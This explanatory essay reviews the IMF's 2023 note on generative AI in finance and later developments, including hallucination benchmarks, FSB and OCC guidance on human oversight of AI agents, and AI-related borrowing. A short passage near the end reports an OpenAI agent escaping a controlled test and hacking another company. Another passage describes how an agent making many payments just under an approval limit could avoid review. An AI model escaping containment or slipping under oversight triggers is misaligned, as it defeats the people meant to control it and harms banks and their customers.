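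To reduce the danger of outages, the British Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical to the financial system, and the financial regulators were due to begin overseeing them jointly in July 2026. This partly closes a gap that Boukherouaa and colleagues had pointed out, that important suppliers might fall outside the regulators' reach. But the oversight concerns the resilience of the companies' services, and does not address the risk that a reliable model could give every bank the same bad advice.

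In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, the Bank of England also warned that common technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many AI agents, programs that can act as well as answer questions, respond to similar information. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions in the October survey, 80 percent had deployed agents, but only 2 percent had any with broad autonomy. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

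## The 2023 note on generative AI in finance

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had more than 100 million users within two months. On 22 August 2023, the IMF published *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a 24-page note on how such systems could affect banks and markets. This time Shabsigh was the first author. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa (2023) went back over the risks in their 2021 paper and asked what generative AI changed.

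A credit model uses facts about a borrower to produce a score, whereas a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and returns text. It has learned from an enormous amount of writing which words tend to follow which. Given "The bank raised its interest", it might put the probability of "rates" at 90 percent and of "income" at 2 percent. It picks a word, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation for the next one, without checking whether the finished sentence is true.

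Shabsigh and Boukherouaa relied mostly on press reports, some early papers and their own reasoning about how the technology works. They gave six financial firms as examples. Capital One and JPMorgan Chase were already using generative AI to detect fraud, apparently with far fewer false alarms, but the other four were still planning or building their systems. Little other evidence was available in 2023, so most of the note is about what might happen.

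### The new risks

According to the 2023 note, public AI systems at the time used what people typed for further training unless they opted out. If a bank employee pasted a client's accounts into a public chatbot, details from them could later appear in an answer to a stranger. Six large banks, including Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, had reportedly barred their staff from using ChatGPT. A private system reduces this risk, but smaller banks might not be able to afford one. It also draws on a narrower set of data, which gives an attacker a clearer target.

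Websites already adjust their pages to rank higher in search results, and Shabsigh and Boukherouaa expected them to start doing the same to influence language models. A lender could fill the web with pages praising its loans, and a chatbot that had learned from those pages might recommend those loans. They thought such deliberate tampering might not matter much yet, because models had learned from text written before 2021, but warned that this could change quickly. The note's appendix mentions applications that let a model search the web, and a page can influence such a model's answers the day it is published.

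A language model can also give a false but plausible answer and defend it confidently, which researchers call hallucination. It might invent a lawsuit in a report on a client, or recommend the wrong product to a customer who doesn't know enough to object. The bank may be unable to find out where the lawsuit came from. Analysts can usually list the data that a credit model learned from, even if they struggle to explain its reasoning, but a language model learned from so much text that matching a given sentence to its sources is extremely hard.

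Banks also train models on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. These records protect customers' privacy and cost less, and generative AI makes them easier to produce, but the generator may pass on its own faults. Suppose 2 percent of a bank's real transfers to new accounts are fraudulent, but only 1 percent of the artificial ones are. A fraud detector trained on the artificial records will underestimate the risk of these transfers by half, and testing it on more records from the same generator won't reveal the error. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa wrote that it was unclear how far generative AI would pass on its faults in this way.

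### From public mood to a sell-off

The boldest claims in the note concern financial stability. The authors made them in a few short points, so a reader has to connect the steps. Joined together, and with property bonds as an invented example, one chain looks like this:

1. Property companies have done well for a year, and most of what people write about them online is enthusiastic.
2. Banks and funds ask generative AI for reports on the sector. The systems draw on that writing, so the reports are enthusiastic too.
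3. Many firms act on the reports and buy the companies' bonds. Prices rise further than the risks justify, and people write still more enthusiastically.
4. Something goes wrong and the mood turns. The reports turn with it, at about the same time for everyone.
5. The firms all try to sell. Liquidity, which here means the ease of selling without pushing the price down, falls just when they need it.

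Ten funds might each hold $50 million of one company's bonds, in a market where buyers will take about $100 million a day at close to the current price. If two funds sell, buyers can take all the bonds at about that price. If all ten sell on the same day, they offer $500 million, and the price has to drop until bargain hunters appear. The news then covers the drop, and the next morning's reports will pick it up from there.

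Investors followed one another into bad trades long before chatbots, and Shabsigh and Boukherouaa had no evidence that AI made this worse. It might not, because two funds with the same report can still do opposite things if one needs cash and the other has plenty. But AI could plausibly make weak sources harder to recognize, since a tidy AI-written report based on a thousand excited posts looks like research, while a trader who read the posts directly would know what they were.

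The market falls of autumn 2026 do not settle the matter. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England found that hedge funds had amplified recent market moves by reducing their borrowing, a mechanism that is much older than generative AI and does not depend on its output.

A bank run could start more simply. Someone could use generative AI to fake a video of the chief executive admitting to huge losses, or a chatbot could make up the losses when a customer asks whether the bank is safe. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If enough depositors withdraw their money, it has to sell assets quickly at low prices, which causes real losses. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa named rumours and malicious content as possible triggers, without citing a case. This chain is more convincing than the first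 because it needs only one believable falsehood. Even a depositor who doubts the story has reason to withdraw, since others may believe it.

### Advice and reception

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa reasoned that because a language model produces text, banks should use it for recommendations and analysis, while people make the decisions and take responsibility for them. They wanted human oversight in proportion to the risk, and distinguished systems that only advise from those that can make and carry out decisions. Financial supervisors, they wrote, needed to build up their institutions, monitor how firms used the technology and work with their counterparts abroad.

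These recommendations are not quite consistent, because if people made every decision, nobody would need to supervise systems that carry out their own. The authors seem to have suspected that banks would use the systems for more than advice.

The note got some attention from specialists. Central Banking's *Generative AI has ‘broad systemic implications’* quoted the authors in its headline and stressed their call for regulators to act now. A month later, the law firm Mayer Brown summarized the risks for its clients in *Generative AI and the financial services industry* (2023). The summary is mostly fair, but it omits bank runs and attributes the authors' views to the IMF. The firm also told readers that tampering with training data was a limited risk because models had learned from pre-2021 text, but left out the authors' warning that this could soon change.

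### The appendix table

An appendix to the note lists eleven language models with their makers, release dates and sizes. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Several entries are wrong:

| Model | Entry in the note | Correct details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, November 2022 | OpenAI, 2020. November 2022 is the date of ChatGPT |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | Google, June 2022, 1.75 trillion parameters | AI21 Labs, August 2021, 178 billion parameters |
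| Megatron-Turing NLG | Google, October 2021, 530 billion parameters | Microsoft and Nvidia. The date and size are right |
| Blender | Blender Institute, Netherlands | Facebook, now Meta. The Dutch institute makes animated films |

Other figures look doubtful. The table gives GPT-4 the same 175 billion parameters as GPT-3, although OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size. It also lists four models from four organisations at 137 billion each. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa named no source for the table, although their paper warns about plausible but false details.

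The errors barely affect the argument, since none of the risks depends on who made a model or how large it is. The authors cite the table only to support the claim that several competitors had released their own systems by March 2023. According to the table's dates, only one rival model, Anthropic's Claude, appeared between ChatGPT's launch and the end of that month. The claim was still right, because Google and Baidu had also introduced chatbots by then.

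### Hallucination three years later

Shabsigh and Boukherouaa expected hallucination to remain a concern for the foreseeable future, and it has. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it by asking models difficult factual questions. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" has a definition that is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

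The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong would have a rate of 100 percent. One that got 20 right and 20 wrong and declined the other 60 would have a rate of 25 percent, even though it gave twice as many wrong answers.

In fall 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis measured 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum effort. These rates are not the percentage of all answers that were false. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. The two measures imply that Opus 5.5 got about 65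 questions in 100 right and 17 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong. A bank might sensibly choose Gemini 4 Carbon because it gave fewer wrong answers, even though it also gave fewer right ones.

Models have improved a good deal on this test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, from the test's early days, reports that only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and that the best net score was 13. The top score is now 54, even though the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. The test measures what a model remembers, but a bank can give its system the relevant documents, so the error rate in the bank's own work could be quite different.

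### When the text is an instruction

The advice that AI should recommend and people should decide is harder to assess because the technology has changed. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa based it on the observation that generative AI produces text, not decisions. An AI agent also produces text, but other software acts on it. If the text instructs a payment system to send $5,000, the agent has made a decision as far as the customer is concerned.

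Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). In a Cambridge survey that the newspaper cites, 52 percent of respondents from the financial sector reported using them. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about such claims because adoption has no clear definition and could mean anything from a pilot project to a system that handles every payment. The Bank of England found that only 2 percent of firms had agents with broad autonomy, which suggests that most still work roughly as the 2023 note recommended.

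International guidance has moved towards human approval for the riskier actions of AI agents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in June 2026. According to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the draft proposed limits on what agents may do and human approval for actions such as transactions above a set amount. The final version followed in October. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

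Having a person check everything would take too many staff, which is why the board did not ask for it. If an agent handles 100,000 payments a day and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight-hour days. If the triggers pick out 1 percent of the payments, seven people can do it. But the bank then depends on its triggers, and an agent that wrongly sends a hundred small payments, each just under the limit, may never have to ask anyone for approval. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes one response to the limits of human review, in which other AI systems do some of the monitoring.

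The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, took a similar approach in November. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduces a framework for the agency's examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI in general.) Under the framework, a use of AI may need stronger controls and more direct human oversight if a failure would do more harm, and it matters less how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple program with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The agency prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it, a division of labour that Shabsigh and Boukherouaa had recommended.

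The FSB's decisions are not binding, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the American framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Existing rules still apply to a bank that uses an agent. The 2023 note called for interim action, and three years later the FSB and the OCC have issued guidance, though the note's authors might have hoped for rules.

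Agents have also created a danger that Shabsigh and Boukherouaa did not foresee in the note. They wrote about criminals who use AI to attack banks and criminals who attack the AI itself, but not about an agent that attacks on its own. In July 2026, according to Reuters, an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. A bank's defences against criminals may not be enough if its own agent goes beyond its instructions.

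### The borrowing behind AI

The note is about financial firms' use of AI. These firms also lend to the companies that build it, and in November 2026 the Bank of England warned that this financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to Morningstar, the Bank estimates that the largest cloud computing companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their total debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion.

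Some of those commitments are hard to see. A technology company can promise to lease a data centre for years while a separate company borrows the money for it. The debt may then stay off the technology company's balance sheet, although the lenders depend on its rent. If AI earns less than investors expect, technology companies could find it difficult to keep such promises. Investors who lose money on AI shares might also have to sell other assets, including government bonds, and push down their prices. A bank could lose money this way even if it had never used a chatbot, and human supervision of its own software would not prevent the loss.
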